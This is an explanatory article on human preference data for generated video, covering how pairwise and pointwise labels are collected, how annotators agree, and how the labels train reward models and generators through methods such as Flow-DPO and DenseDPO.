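# Human preference data for generated video: how it is collected, how far annotators agree, and what it costs

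## What a preference label for generated video is and what it is used for

A text-to-video model is an AI model that generates a short clip from a written description, called a prompt. A preference label records a person's judgment, after watching two clips made from the same prompt, that one is better or that they are tied. The person is called an annotator. AI companies and university groups collect tens of thousands of these labels to train video generators and rank competing ones. They rely on people because no formula yet reliably predicts how good a clip looks to a viewer.

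### Where the two clips come from

Recent generators make video out of random noise. *GenRM-Flow* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, rectified flow. Training mixes a real clip $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $t$ is the proportion of noise, between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows its predictions backwards, step by step, to $t = 0$. The prompt is an input at every step.

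A prompt such as "a dog runs along a beach" doesn't specify the breed, the camera angle or the gait. These depend partly on the random noise the model starts from, so the same model can produce different clips from the same prompt. Different models also have different tendencies. A number called the seed determines the noise, and some evaluators fix it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, sets the seed to 42 for every model that allows it to be set, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

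### An example record

The record below is invented, but it follows the format that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* to train a scoring model named VideoReward. Three annotators judge each pair of clips and give a separate answer on each of three dimensions: visual quality, motion quality, and text alignment (how well the clip shows what the prompt asked for).

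Prompt: "A brown dog runs along a beach at sunset, then shakes the water off its coat."

Clip A (5 seconds, first generator): a sharp picture, but the dog only trots and never shakes.

Clip B (5 seconds, second generator): the dog runs and shakes itself; the picture is softer, and a hind leg vanishes for a moment.

| Dimension | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
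| Visual quality | A | A | A | A wins |
| Motion quality | B | A | B | B wins, after a reviewer's decision |
| Text alignment | B | B | B | B wins |

This record has no column for the better video overall. Liu and colleagues asked for an overall verdict only in their separate test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, so anyone who wants a single winner from this record has to decide how to weigh a sharp picture against a dog that does what the prompt says.

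Real records can hold much more. In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues print a record whose prompt asks for a woman and a horse adorned with flowers. It includes the exact text given to the generator for each clip, twelve possible harm tags per clip, and six preferences between the two clips. The crowdworkers preferred the first clip on all six, although the second came from a longer, more elaborate version of the prompt.

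Two of those six preferences are overall verdicts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues keep them apart because they can conflict. A faithful rendering of a gory prompt is both helpful and harmful, and an annotator who could give only one answer would have to weigh helpfulness against harm. Annotators compare the clips on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics before judging helpfulness, and go through the harm tags, which range from violence to racial discrimination, before judging harmlessness. SafeSora covers 14,711 prompts, 57,333 clips and 51,691 labelled pairs. By design, nearly half of the prompts might lead to harmful video, and about 24% of the clips carry at least one harm tag. If an annotator called a tagged clip safer than an untagged one, Dai and colleagues treated the answer as noise and marked it invalid.

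### Comparing two clips or scoring one

All of these are pairwise comparisons, in which the annotator sees two videos and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The alternative is a pointwise rating, which scores a single video, usually on a 3- or 5-point scale.

With more than three generators, rating every clip takes fewer tasks than comparing every pair, because $n$ generators yield $n$ clips per prompt but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) used both formats on nine generators, which yield 36 pairs per prompt. Rating every clip for 500 prompts took 4,500 tasks, whereas comparing every pair for as many prompts would take 18,000.

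Ratings are hard to compare because one annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and the same annotator's scale can drift over an afternoon. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos*, already had average scores for 20,000 clips of people, but added 60,000 pairs because they considered the scores noisy and ambiguous. Liu and colleagues had annotators both rate and compare the same clips, then trained one scoring model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. The model trained on comparisons did better at every training set size, though the margin was modest. On VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, it matched people's preferences on 72.6% of pairs, against 70.2% for the model trained on ratings. On an older test set with weaker generators, both scored about 71%. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that annotators who give two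 clips the same score can often still say which they prefer.

A comparison doesn't record how good either clip is, however, so one of two bad clips can still win. *Reward Lightning* (2026) addresses this by having annotators rate each clip as poor, acceptable or excellent on three dimensions. A fixed rule converts the ratings into win, tie or lose and drops any pair in which neither clip is at least acceptable on all three, which would not be possible if annotators had recorded only which clip was better.

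### Training a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a clip and returns a score, or one score per dimension. Its developers train it on labelled pairs to score the preferred clip above the rejected one. The training target comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two clips' scores to the probability that one is preferred. The reward model can then score far more clips than people could watch, and developers tune the generator to produce clips that score highly. The labels therefore affect both the reward model and the generator, and Fu and colleagues point out that any error in the reward model's scoring passes into the generator.

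### Training the generator directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Each training step takes a preferred clip $x^w$ and a rejected clip $x^l$ for the same prompt and adds noise to both. Two networks then predict the velocity: the generator in training, and a frozen copy from before training, the reference. Write $g(x)$ for the reference's squared prediction error on a clip minus the trained generator's error, so that $g$ is positive where training has helped. Liu and colleagues' version, Flow-DPO, minimizes

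$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\left(g(x^w) - g(x^l)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the generator to the reference. The loss falls when the generator improves more on preferred clips than on rejected ones. A strict derivation makes $\beta$ shrink as the noise grows, but Liu and colleagues got better results with a constant $\beta$. With the shrinking $\beta$, they saw visual artefacts and reward hacking (scores rise while the videos do not improve).

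Fu and colleagues noticed that $g$ is itself a usable score, so a generator trained this way can also serve as a reward model, and the two uses overlap. After DPO on 79,797 labelled pairs, their larger generator picked the clip that people had preferred in 89% of 4,800 held-out pairs. A conventional reward model of Liu and colleagues' design did so in 78%.

### Ranking generators

Preference labels are also used to rank video generators. People vote between two clips from different generators without knowing which generator made which, and a statistical fit turns the wins and losses into one score per generator. Arena (2026), a public voting site, ranked 39 models on 12 May 2026 using 420,893 votes. Five months earlier, when the site was called LMArena, the same ranking (*Text-to-Video Arena*, 2025) had 26 models and 106,254 votes. Even with the larger number of votes, models close in rank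 are hard to separate. In May the third-placed model scored 1372 ± 11 and the eighth 1357 ± 7, so their margins overlap. Artificial Analysis runs a similar ranking but counts only votes from evaluators it has screened.

Small rankings can also be used to test automatic judges. *WorldJen* (2026) collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators on six generators and used the resulting ranking to evaluate a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images or video and text as input and answers in text) as a judge.

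### Why automatic measures did not make people unnecessary

The best-known automatic measure is Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). To compute it, researchers run a set of real videos and a set of generated ones through I3D, a network built to recognise human actions, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. They summarise each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and calculate how far apart the two summaries lie, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

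$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. The formula compares whole sets of clips, so it cannot show which of two clips is better. It also does not check whether a clip matches its prompt.

FVD also measures motion poorly. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped real videos in two ways. In one set, the warp stayed the same throughout each video. In the other, it was slightly weaker but changed from frame to frame, so the picture visibly wobbled. Most people would pick the first set as closer to the originals, yet it got the worse FVD, 317.10 against 310.52 for the wobbling set. When Ge and colleagues matched the quality of the individual frames, the wobble raised FVD by 36% on time-lapse skies but by under 4% on videos of faces.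 They also lowered FVD drastically by picking 2,048 clips from a pool eight times as large, although every clip in the pool was frozen.

Part of this problem can be fixed. Ge and colleagues traced the bias to the I3D features. When they used features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned from unlabelled video, one kind of wobble raised the distance about five times as much as it did with I3D. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure*, confirm this explanation by splitting the distance into directions. Directions tied to appearance account for more of the distance than those tied to flicker when I3D is used, but less when VideoMAE-v2 is used. They still describe the Fréchet distance as a de facto standard. Some researchers now report it mainly out of habit. *MAD* (2026), a paper on generated driving video, includes FVD "for completeness" and notes that it does not strictly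 follow human preference.

Replacing the single number with many does not remove the need for people either. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own automatic measure, but the researchers still had to collect human preferences on every dimension to show that the measures worked. *IsoVRBench* (2026) goes further and trains a reward model without human votes, on 160,000 pairs whose labels follow from how the researchers constructed them. The model beat VideoReward on one benchmark (60.1 against 56.3) and trailed it on three, by between 1.7 and 5.2 points. These close results suggest that training may come to need fewer people, but checking the results still needs them, since benchmarks such as VideoGen-RewardBench consist of human judgements.

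### What video adds to the task

Comparing two video clips takes longer than comparing two images, which an annotator can view side by side and compare at a glance. Artificial Analysis shows 10-second clips and accepts a vote only after each has played for at least 8 seconds, so an evaluator who watches them in turn needs at least 16 seconds before voting. Two long texts also take time to compare, but a reader can skim them and go back to a sentence, while a video keeps changing as the annotator watches.

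Some faults in generated video last only a fraction of a second. At 24 frames per second, a hand that has six fingers for five frames is wrong for about a fifth of a second, somewhere among the 240 frames of a 10-second clip. Wu and colleagues list melting faces, missing fingers and extra arms among the typical faults in generated video of people. An annotator who blinks or is watching the background will miss such a fault, and one who saw it may honestly give the opposite answer. Pausing helps annotators spot a bad hand but not flicker, because every frame can look fine when only the change between frames is wrong.

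Motion can also conflict with avoiding visual defects, because the easiest way to prevent broken limbs and flicker is to have almost nothing move. Huang and colleagues found that a static clip can score well on their measures of consistency, flicker and smoothness, so they added a measure of the amount of movement to offset this. Human annotators face the same trade-off with less guidance. Liu and colleagues' guidelines put both stability between frames and clear movement under motion quality, so someone comparing a steady trot with a lively run in which a leg vanishes has to weigh the two in a single answer. Annotator 2 in the invented record chose the steady trot, which is hard to call a mistake.

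### A short chronology of datasets

The dates are those of the papers, and a dataset may not be free to download even if its paper is out. The 2025 VideoReward set has more human-labelled pairs than any of the later sets here.

- 2024, VBench: human pairwise preferences on 16 dimensions, with about 100 prompts per dimension and, at first, four generators.
- 2024, VideoFeedback: pointwise scores for about 37,600 clips, each 1 to 3 seconds long.
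- 2024, SafeSora: 51,691 pairs.
- January 2025, VideoReward: 182,000 labelled pairs from 108,000 clips and 12 generators.
- April 2026, *AesRM* (2026): about 80,000 clips for 20,000 prompts, with experts' choices of the most and least beautiful clip for each prompt.
- July 2026, *Reward Lightning*: 64,390 pairs.
- July 2026, HVEval+, the set by Wu and colleagues: 60,000 pairs and 60,000 average scores.
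- August 2026, *FIRM-Video* (2026): about 90,000 annotations on 29,348 clips from two earlier human preference datasets.
- November 2026, *GenRM-Flow*: 84,597 pairs from 48,757 clips and 10 generators, with 40 annotators judging motion quality only.

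## Choosing the prompts and building the pairs of videos

Before annotators see any videos, researchers choose the prompts, the generators, and the pairs of clips to compare. These choices limit what researchers can learn from the labels. For example, if no prompt describes someone running, even careful votes won't show which generator renders a runner's legs well.

### Where prompts come from

VidProM, a public log of prompts written by users of video generators, contains 1.67 million different prompts and 6.69 million clips that four generators made from them, according to *Distinguish Any Fake Videos* (2024). *VideoUFO* (2025), a dataset of real clips on topics that users ask for, drew those topics from VidProM because no other public set of real users' prompts reached a million. *VideoUFO* converted each prompt into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar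 lists into topics. A preference dataset can use the same grouping to keep a few popular subjects from making up most of its prompts.

Prompts taken from raw logs need cleaning. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a report on a commercial video generator, describes taking prompts from online users and training data, balancing the mix, and discarding duplicates and ambiguous prompts. Two annotators who interpret an ambiguous prompt differently may disagree about text alignment even when they notice the same things on screen.

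Liu and colleagues took prompts from the internet, sorted them into eight categories such as animals, food and vehicles, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to expand them. They removed repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe prompts and ran the rest through their own rewriting model, which left 16,000 prompts. Longer prompts give annotators more details to check but read less like what a person would type. That difference may matter little in practice, because Seedance also rewrites its users' prompts into detailed captions before generating a clip.

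Captions of real videos have a different advantage because they describe things that somebody has filmed. The prompts in *Reward Lightning* come from Koala-36M, a collection of captioned video. For *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) needed prompts for video with sound, so they gathered 10,173 clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television. An AI model captioned the clips, but its captions were full of timestamps and fragments, so a language model rewrote them as continuous descriptions. About 9,000 of the 10,083 rewritten prompts passed the final checks.

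A filter can also narrow the subject matter on purpose. For *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) wanted videos of difficult movement, so they had GPT-4o keep captions about actions such as skateboard jumps and spinning kicks. They told it to reject slow motion, time-lapse, aerial shots, cartoons and scenes with more than five main subjects, as well as any caption it was unsure about. This step and filters for length, picture quality and motion left about 55,000 captioned videos. Their findings on motion, described below, therefore provide little evidence about animation or crowds.

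### Pairs from different generators

Comparing all $N$ generators takes $N(N-1)/2$ pairs per prompt, which quickly becomes too many to label as $N$ grows. Liu and colleagues' 12 generators would make 66 pairs per prompt, or more than a million for 16,000 prompts, and they labelled 182,000 pairs. Four of the newer generators rendered every prompt, while most of the others rendered about 6,000. As a result, the six newest generators filled about 82% of the places in the pairs.

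Fu and colleagues had ten generators and picked six to eight at random for each of their 7,170 prompts, which gives 15 to 28 possible pairs per prompt instead of the 45 from using all ten. They converted every clip to 5 seconds, 832 × 480 pixels and 16 frames per second, which hides some easy clues to which generator made it. After the vote, they dropped ties and pairs with low annotator agreement, then rebalanced the rest across prompt categories and combinations of generators.

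Clips from different generators often differ a lot, so many choices are clear and a reward model trains on many kinds of failure. Ranking generators also requires such pairs. But the reward model may learn to recognise the generator instead of judging the clip. *IsoVRBench* shows that the names of the two generators alone can predict 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench, a set of human votes on early generated clips.

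Some of that is expected, since better generators make better clips. *IsoVRBench* therefore also tests whether reward models detect faults unrelated to which generator made the clip. One test cut a clip into six segments and shuffled them, leaving every frame intact. People preferred the original in every pair they saw, but the best of nine reward models did so in only 60.8% of pairs. That model was VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues trained on pairs from different generators. It also had the highest average across eight tests, 73.3%, so training on such pairs evidently doesn't teach a model only to recognize generators. The choice of pairs also can't fully explain the poor results on shuffled clips, because GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model not trained as a video reward model, scored 58.9%.

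### Pairs from one generator

When both clips in a pair come from the same generator with different random seeds, the generator's identity gives no clue about which clip is better. These pairs also help improve the generator, because they show which of its outputs people prefer, but they are harder to judge than pairs from different generators.

Huang, Tu and colleagues built both easy and hard pairs because a reward model that starts training on near-ties may give unstable judgments, while one trained only on easy pairs may rely on superficial traits of particular generators. For the 4,390 easy pairs, they matched videos from a weaker generator, Ovi, with videos from stronger ones. For the 9,146 hard pairs, they ran one model twice with different seeds. In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, an AI model agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones.

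A reward model trained on clips from a single generator can also overfit to that generator. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained only on clips from Wan2.1, an open generator from Alibaba. It could still detect distorted limbs in clips from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo 3. It transferred poorly when the clips were free of noise, because it had overfitted to patterns specific to Wan2.1, and better when the researchers added a lot of noise, which hides fine texture but leaves large deformities visible.

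Sometimes every clip is bad. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, show three clips of the same prompt, all with badly drawn limbs, and point out that annotators would struggle to pick a winner. They use a real video as the winning clip instead. *Reward Lightning* combines this idea with three other kinds of pair:

| Pair | Number | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, different seeds | 30,000 | Five professional annotators |
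| Different generators | 17,390 | Expert labels from an earlier dataset, VisionRewardDB |
| Real video against generated video | 12,000 | The real video always wins |
| Full generation against only 1–4 steps | 5,000 | The full generation always wins |

Of the 64,390 pairs, 17,000 needed no vote. The pairs with few steps prepare the reward model for the blurry output of sped-up generators.

Easy pairs can interfere with learning from subtle ones, because training keeps rewarding the model for widening the score gap between videos it can already tell apart. *Reward Lightning* caps the gap that counts on an easy pair at the recent average gap on hard pairs. With the cap, the reward model reached 72.24% accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, counting ties. Without it, accuracy fell to 62.15%, below the 65.12% reached with the cap but without any real videos. This suggests that easy pairs can reduce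 accuracy overall if their influence isn't limited.

### Why the labels may favour slow clips

Even two clips from the same generator can differ in how much motion they contain. Wu, Kag and colleagues argue that this skews preference data. Clips with more motion tend to have more defects, so annotators often choose the nearly still one, and training on these choices then makes the generator produce clips with less motion.

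To test this, the researchers used their own text-to-video model to make two 5-second clips from independent noise for each of 30,000 prompts. Two annotators judged each pair and a reviewer corrected errors. After removing ties, the researchers had about 10,000 pairs, which they used for ordinary DPO. Picture quality, consistency and text alignment improved, but the amount of movement fell. On 419 prompts about people in action, VBench's score for movement dropped from 83.69 to 72.55. On VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion, it dropped from 84.16 to 80.25.

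Reward models can pick up the same tendency. Wu, Kag and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame. VisionReward, a reward model that weights its separate scores to match people's overall choices, scored the frozen copy higher in 68–71% of cases. VideoReward, which averages separately judged dimensions, did so in at most about 20%. *McSc* (2025) also reports that a reward model's motion scores correlate negatively with its other quality scores, so it gives a pair less weight in training if the preferred clip has little motion.

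These results show that training on the labels can reduce movement, but not that annotators dislike it. Wu, Kag and colleagues told their annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency (whether things stay stable from frame to frame). The annotators weren't asked to consider the amount of movement, so choosing the clean, slow clip was often reasonable.

Training on human preferences need not make video slower. Fu and colleagues' annotators judged motion quality alone, and training with the resulting reward model raised the VBench movement score of the smaller of two generators from 65.19 to 73.46. The pairs, generators and training method all differed from those of Wu, Kag and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels caused the different result.

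ByteDance Seed accounts for trade-offs between dimensions when it selects pairs. Annotators pick the best and worst clips on one dimension, and the best clip must be at least as good as the worst on every other dimension. This should exclude pairs in which one clip is cleaner only because it has less movement, if movement is one of the dimensions.

### Making two clips from one real video

Wu, Kag and colleagues' solution is to give both clips nearly the same movement. They take a real video $x$ that matches the prompt, mix two copies of it with different random noise, and let the generator remove the noise from each:

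$$x_\eta^A = (1-\eta)x + \eta\epsilon^A, \qquad x_\eta^B = (1-\eta)x + \eta\epsilon^B$$

The two noise samples are $\epsilon^A$ and $\epsilon^B$, and $\eta$ is the proportion of noise. When $\eta = 1$, none of the real video is left and the process is ordinary generation. The researchers drew $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. A generator forms the broad movement in its early steps and the details later. Since guided generation skips the earliest steps, both clips follow the real video's movement but differ in details such as hands and faces. Skipping steps also takes less computation. At $\eta = 0.75$, a generator that normally runs 40 steps runs only 30.

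Both clips in a pair need the same $\eta$. When the researchers used different values, people usually preferred the clip closer to the real video, but training on these pairs didn't improve the generator. The researchers suspect that the generator learned to recognise statistical traces of $\eta$ instead of the defects people had noticed.

Guided pairs preserved much more movement than ordinary ones. On the 419 action prompts, the movement score after training was 79.95, against 72.55 with ordinary pairs. But picture quality and text alignment suffered, partly because guided clips are less varied, and partly because the winning and losing clips share many good pixels and DPO pushes the generator away from the whole losing clip, including its good parts.

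The researchers checked this second explanation on 5,195 real photographs, using the image generator Flux. They blurred a patch covering 6.25% of each picture and measured Flux's prediction errors. The errors also rose outside the patch, where nothing had changed. If the blurred picture were the loser in a pair, DPO would increase those errors further, making the generator worse at parts of the image it had handled well.

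### One label for each second

In DenseDPO, annotators label each one-second segment of a guided pair separately. This is possible because the two clips show roughly the same action at the same time. Suppose a dog loses a leg in second 2 of clip A and grows a fifth leg in second 4 of clip B. An annotator who labels the whole pair must call it a tie or decide which defect is worse. With separate labels, B wins second 2, A wins second 4, and the rest are ties. In more than 60% of the pairs in the dataset, each clip won at least one segment.

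For training, let $l_f$ be 1 if clip A wins segment $f$, −1 if clip B wins it, and 0 for a tie. As in the DPO formula in the previous section, $g$ measures how much better the generator predicts a clip than its frozen reference does, but now separately for each segment:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_f l_f\left(g_f(A) - g_f(B)\right)\right)\right]$$

Each clip is thus a good example in the seconds it won and a bad example in the seconds it lost. Tied seconds have no effect, which reduces how much training penalizes pixels that were fine in both clips.

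The table gives VisionReward's scores on VideoJAM-bench. Higher is better, and for movement it means more of it.

| Training | Pairs shown to annotators | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Guided pairs, one label each | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
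| DenseDPO | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

DenseDPO matched ordinary DPO almost exactly on the first three scores and kept all of the original movement. Human viewers also saw clearly more movement in DenseDPO's clips than in ordinary DPO's, and rated the two about equal on everything else.

Wu, Kag and colleagues describe this as using one third of the labelled data. That is true of the number of pairs, but labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs a single label each. More of the work was usable, however. Over 80% of the second-by-second pairs had at least one segment with a winner, compared with only about a third of the pairs with a single label.

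The gain comes from training on the separate segments, not just from annotators watching short segments more carefully. When the researchers combined each pair's segment labels into one by majority vote and trained on that, visual quality came to 0.342, no better than with ordinary whole-clip labels on guided pairs. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered visual quality only from 0.376 to 0.368, but flipping 40% lowered it to 0.250. Doubling the number of labels raised visual quality to 0.395. Half-second segments cost twice as much to label as one-second segments and performed about as well, while two-second segments did worse.

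Wu, Kag and colleagues also tried AI models as labellers for these segments. The main restriction is that every prompt needs a matching real video, which rules out scenes that nobody has filmed. They suggest starting both clips from the same still image instead, which would keep the scene similar but allow more variation. Their experiments covered only one generator and 5-second clips.

### How preference data ages

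Annotators compare particular clips, so their labels reflect the faults typical of video generators at the time. VideoScore, an early reward model, was trained on human scores of clips 1 to 3 seconds long. Liu and colleagues tested it on GenAI-Bench, whose 2-second clips come from similarly early generators, and on their own VideoGen-RewardBench, which uses newer ones. Excluding ties, VideoScore matched human preferences on 71.69% of the GenAI-Bench pairs but only 50.22% of the newer pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

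Liu and colleagues think a reward model trained on early clips does worse on newer ones because it penalises glitches that newer generators have mostly stopped making, and misses fine detail and longer movements. VisionReward's score also fell on the newer clips, but only from 72.41% to 67.59%. VideoReward, which was trained mainly on clips from newer generators, scored 72.89% on the old clips and 73.59% on the new ones. In this test, training on labels for newer video also worked for older video, but VideoScore's training on older video did not carry over to newer video.

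An older reward model can still be useful, however. In the *IsoVRBench* tests, the original VideoScore scored clips from Wan2.2, a generator much newer than VideoScore's training data, above those from a smaller version of Wan2.2 in 81.5% of pairs. It can apparently still detect a large difference in quality between modern clips. Its result on VideoGen-RewardBench suggests that it fails when the differences are less obvious or of a kind it wasn't trained to detect.

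### Whether labels from 2024 and 2025 still serve

The clips in Liu and colleagues' training set last 3 to 6 seconds, and annotators did not judge their sound. Newer generators such as Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and Kling 2.6 produce sound along with the picture, and clips have become longer. How much the older labels still help depends on what the reward model has to judge.

Older pairs probably remain useful for visible defects. A hand with six fingers is wrong in a clip of any age, and the reward model trained on Wan2.1 could find deformed bodies in other generators' clips. Developers in 2026 also still reuse old material. *Reward Lightning* includes the older VisionRewardDB pairs alongside 30,000 new ones, and *FIRM-Video* adds new annotations to clips from earlier datasets.

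Clip length is a bigger problem. If most 5-second guided pairs already have different winners at different moments, a single label will fit a 15-second pair even less well. Longer clips can also fail in ways that short ones rarely do, such as a character's face changing after a cut. ByteDance Seed trained Seedance on clips of up to 12 seconds, some with several shots, but a reward model trained only on short single shots has no examples of what should stay the same from one shot to the next. New data may not fill this gap. Fu and colleagues included the recent Kling 3.0, but converted every clip to 5 seconds and asked only about motion.

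Labels on silent clips can't teach a reward model about sound, such as whether a door's slam is heard at the right moment. Huang, Tu and colleagues argue that adding a separate score for audio quality doesn't solve this, because good pictures and good sound may not belong together. A funeral with cheerful music, for example, could score well on both. The team therefore collected new comparisons in which annotators watched and listened to the whole clip.

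One way to keep up with new generators is to replace old pairs routinely. ByteDance Seed alternates between improving its generator and improving its reward models over several rounds. *IsoVRBench* can rebuild its pairs from any new generator's clips, because the fault it introduces determines the label, and people need to check each type of fault only once. But this works only for faults that researchers already know how to produce, such as stuttering motion or a video that omits a detail from the prompt. People still have to watch a new generator's clips to find unfamiliar faults.

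## What annotators are asked and how they may answer

After pairing the clips, researchers decide what to ask about them, and the dataset keeps only what the answer format lets annotators enter. An annotator who has watched the two beach clips in the invented record knows that clip A is sharper, that the dog in clip B does what the prompt describes, and that a leg vanished for a moment. Depending on the dataset, the annotator can respond using two, three or six buttons, a scale from 1 to 5, a list of yes/no questions, or a tool for drawing a box around the leg.

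### The VideoReward collection

Liu and colleagues had three annotators independently judge each of the 182,000 pairs of VideoReward clips, which come from 12 generators. On each of the three dimensions, every annotator chose "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" and also scored both clips from 1 to 5. If the three disagreed, another person reviewed the pair and decided the stored label. The comparisons alone come to about 1.6 million answers, not counting the scores or reviews.

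Annotators also flagged unsafe clips, which the team removed. The team used a further 13,000 pairs, made from prompts outside the training set, to monitor the reward model during training. For VideoGen-RewardBench, annotators compared 26,457 pairs from 420 prompts but gave no scores.

### Choosing a winner, with or without ties

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which the annotator has to pick one of two clips. In *WorldJen*, annotators had to choose even when they saw no difference, to prevent abstentions. The software randomly placed the clips in each pair on the left and right, so an annotator who tends to pick the left clip when unsure would not favour any one generator. The screen showed a short summary of the prompt, and annotators who didn't hover over it to read the full text were judging the clips against the summary.

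A forced choice records a guess the same way as a firm preference. This matters little when ranking six generators, because random guesses help each generator about as often as they hurt it. In training data, though, every guess labels one clip preferred and the other rejected, and DPO treats that pair like any other.

The usual remedy for forced choices between similar clips is to offer a third answer. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) used good–same–bad, in which annotators judge whether a new model's clip is better than, the same as or worse than the old model's. They argue that "same" spares annotators from forced, noisy decisions when the difference is subtle. Teams usually report the result as one number, the share of "good" answers minus the share of "bad" ones. Xue and colleagues report a 31% overall improvement after training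 their generator with reward models. If they used the usual formula, the new clips might have won 31% of comparisons and lost none, or won 65% and lost 34%. The share of "same" answers would distinguish these cases, so it needs to be reported with the score.

What counts as a tie also depends on the instructions. *DUAL-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allowed a tie only if the annotator could not distinguish the clips on the dimension in question. An annotator who sees a slight difference should therefore pick a winner under that rule, but may answer "same" under Xue and colleagues' instructions. Tie rates can be compared across datasets only if the instructions match.

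Ties can make up more than half of the labels, as they do for motion quality in VideoGen-RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues include ties in a model's accuracy, they count two videos as tied if the model's scores for them differ by less than a threshold, which they choose to maximize accuracy. A model that assigns scores at random does best by calling every pair a tie, and it reached 59% on motion quality, so about 59% of those labels must be ties. Any accuracy figure for motion quality that excludes ties covers only the other 41%.

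Many teams discard ties before training, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this wastes information. They trained their first pairwise reward model without ties. With ties counted, its accuracy on motion was 59.4%, hardly better than calling every pair a tie. When they added the tied pairs, using a formula that gives ties their own probability, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion and from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality. A tie can't be used as a DPO pair because neither clip is preferred, but a reward model can learn from it which differences people don't notice or don't care about.

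### Strength of preference

Some teams also ask annotators how much better the winner is. *WorldJen* gives them six buttons, for rating either clip as much, clearly or slightly better than the other. "Slightly better" also serves as the best guess for pairs that look equal, which recovers some of the information that a forced choice loses.

Annotators use strength labels such as "much better" differently. Two annotators in the *WorldJen* study each judged all 750 pairs, and one chose "much better" 56.5% of the time while the other chose it 5.2% of the time. *WorldJen* assigns weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the three strengths, which would make the first annotator's average vote count about 39% more than the second's, although nothing suggests that the first annotator was a better judge. The human ranking therefore uses only the direction of each vote. The weights are used only in a separate calculation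 that fits AI scores to human choices.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a single scale to record the direction and strength of preference for its test set of 1,000 video pairs. Annotators rated each pair from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no preference, and the average became the label. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects whether preferences were mild or strong. But ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, the same label a pair gets when both annotators have no preference.

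### Ranking several clips

When a prompt has more than two clips, annotators can rank them. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to rank several clips that their generator made for each prompt, then converted the rankings into pairs for a test set. Each time they retrained their reward model, they accepted the new version only if it agreed with the annotators on at least 75% of these pairs.

Ranking is efficient because putting four clips in order gives six labelled pairs. Comparing the same clips two at a time would take six tasks and twelve viewings instead of four, not counting replays. Picking only the best and worst of the four, much as the experts did for *AesRM*, is even easier and labels five of the six pairs, all except the middle two.

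The six pairs are not independent, however. If an annotator forgets a fault in the third clip and ranks it first, up to three pairs are wrong. A ranking also can't record contradictions. Someone comparing pairs might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would suggest that the clips are close or that the annotator is weighing different things each time. Nor does a ranking show how much better each clip is than the next, or whether even the first is any good.

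### Scores on three or five points

A pointwise rating shows whether a clip is good, provided that annotators understand the levels in the same way. Yang and colleagues defined three levels: "good" means no observable flaws, "normal" means minor imperfections that don't severely affect how the clip comes across, and "bad" means significant violations that reduce quality or realism. These are easier to apply consistently than five unlabelled numbers, but they separate fewer clips. If annotators used all levels equally often and the scores of the two clips in a pair were unrelated, a third of pairs would tie on a three-point scale and a fifth on a five-point scale. Real scores tend to bunch around a few levels, which produces more ties.

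Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores. The model trained on comparisons did better, but the gap shrank as the training data grew, and they expect it to become negligible with enough good data.

The table shows how often each model matched people on VideoGen-RewardBench, in per cent.

| | Scores, ties excluded | Pairs, ties excluded | Scores, ties counted | Pairs, ties counted |
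|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.2 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| Visual quality | 73.6 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Motion quality | 65.6 | 73.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
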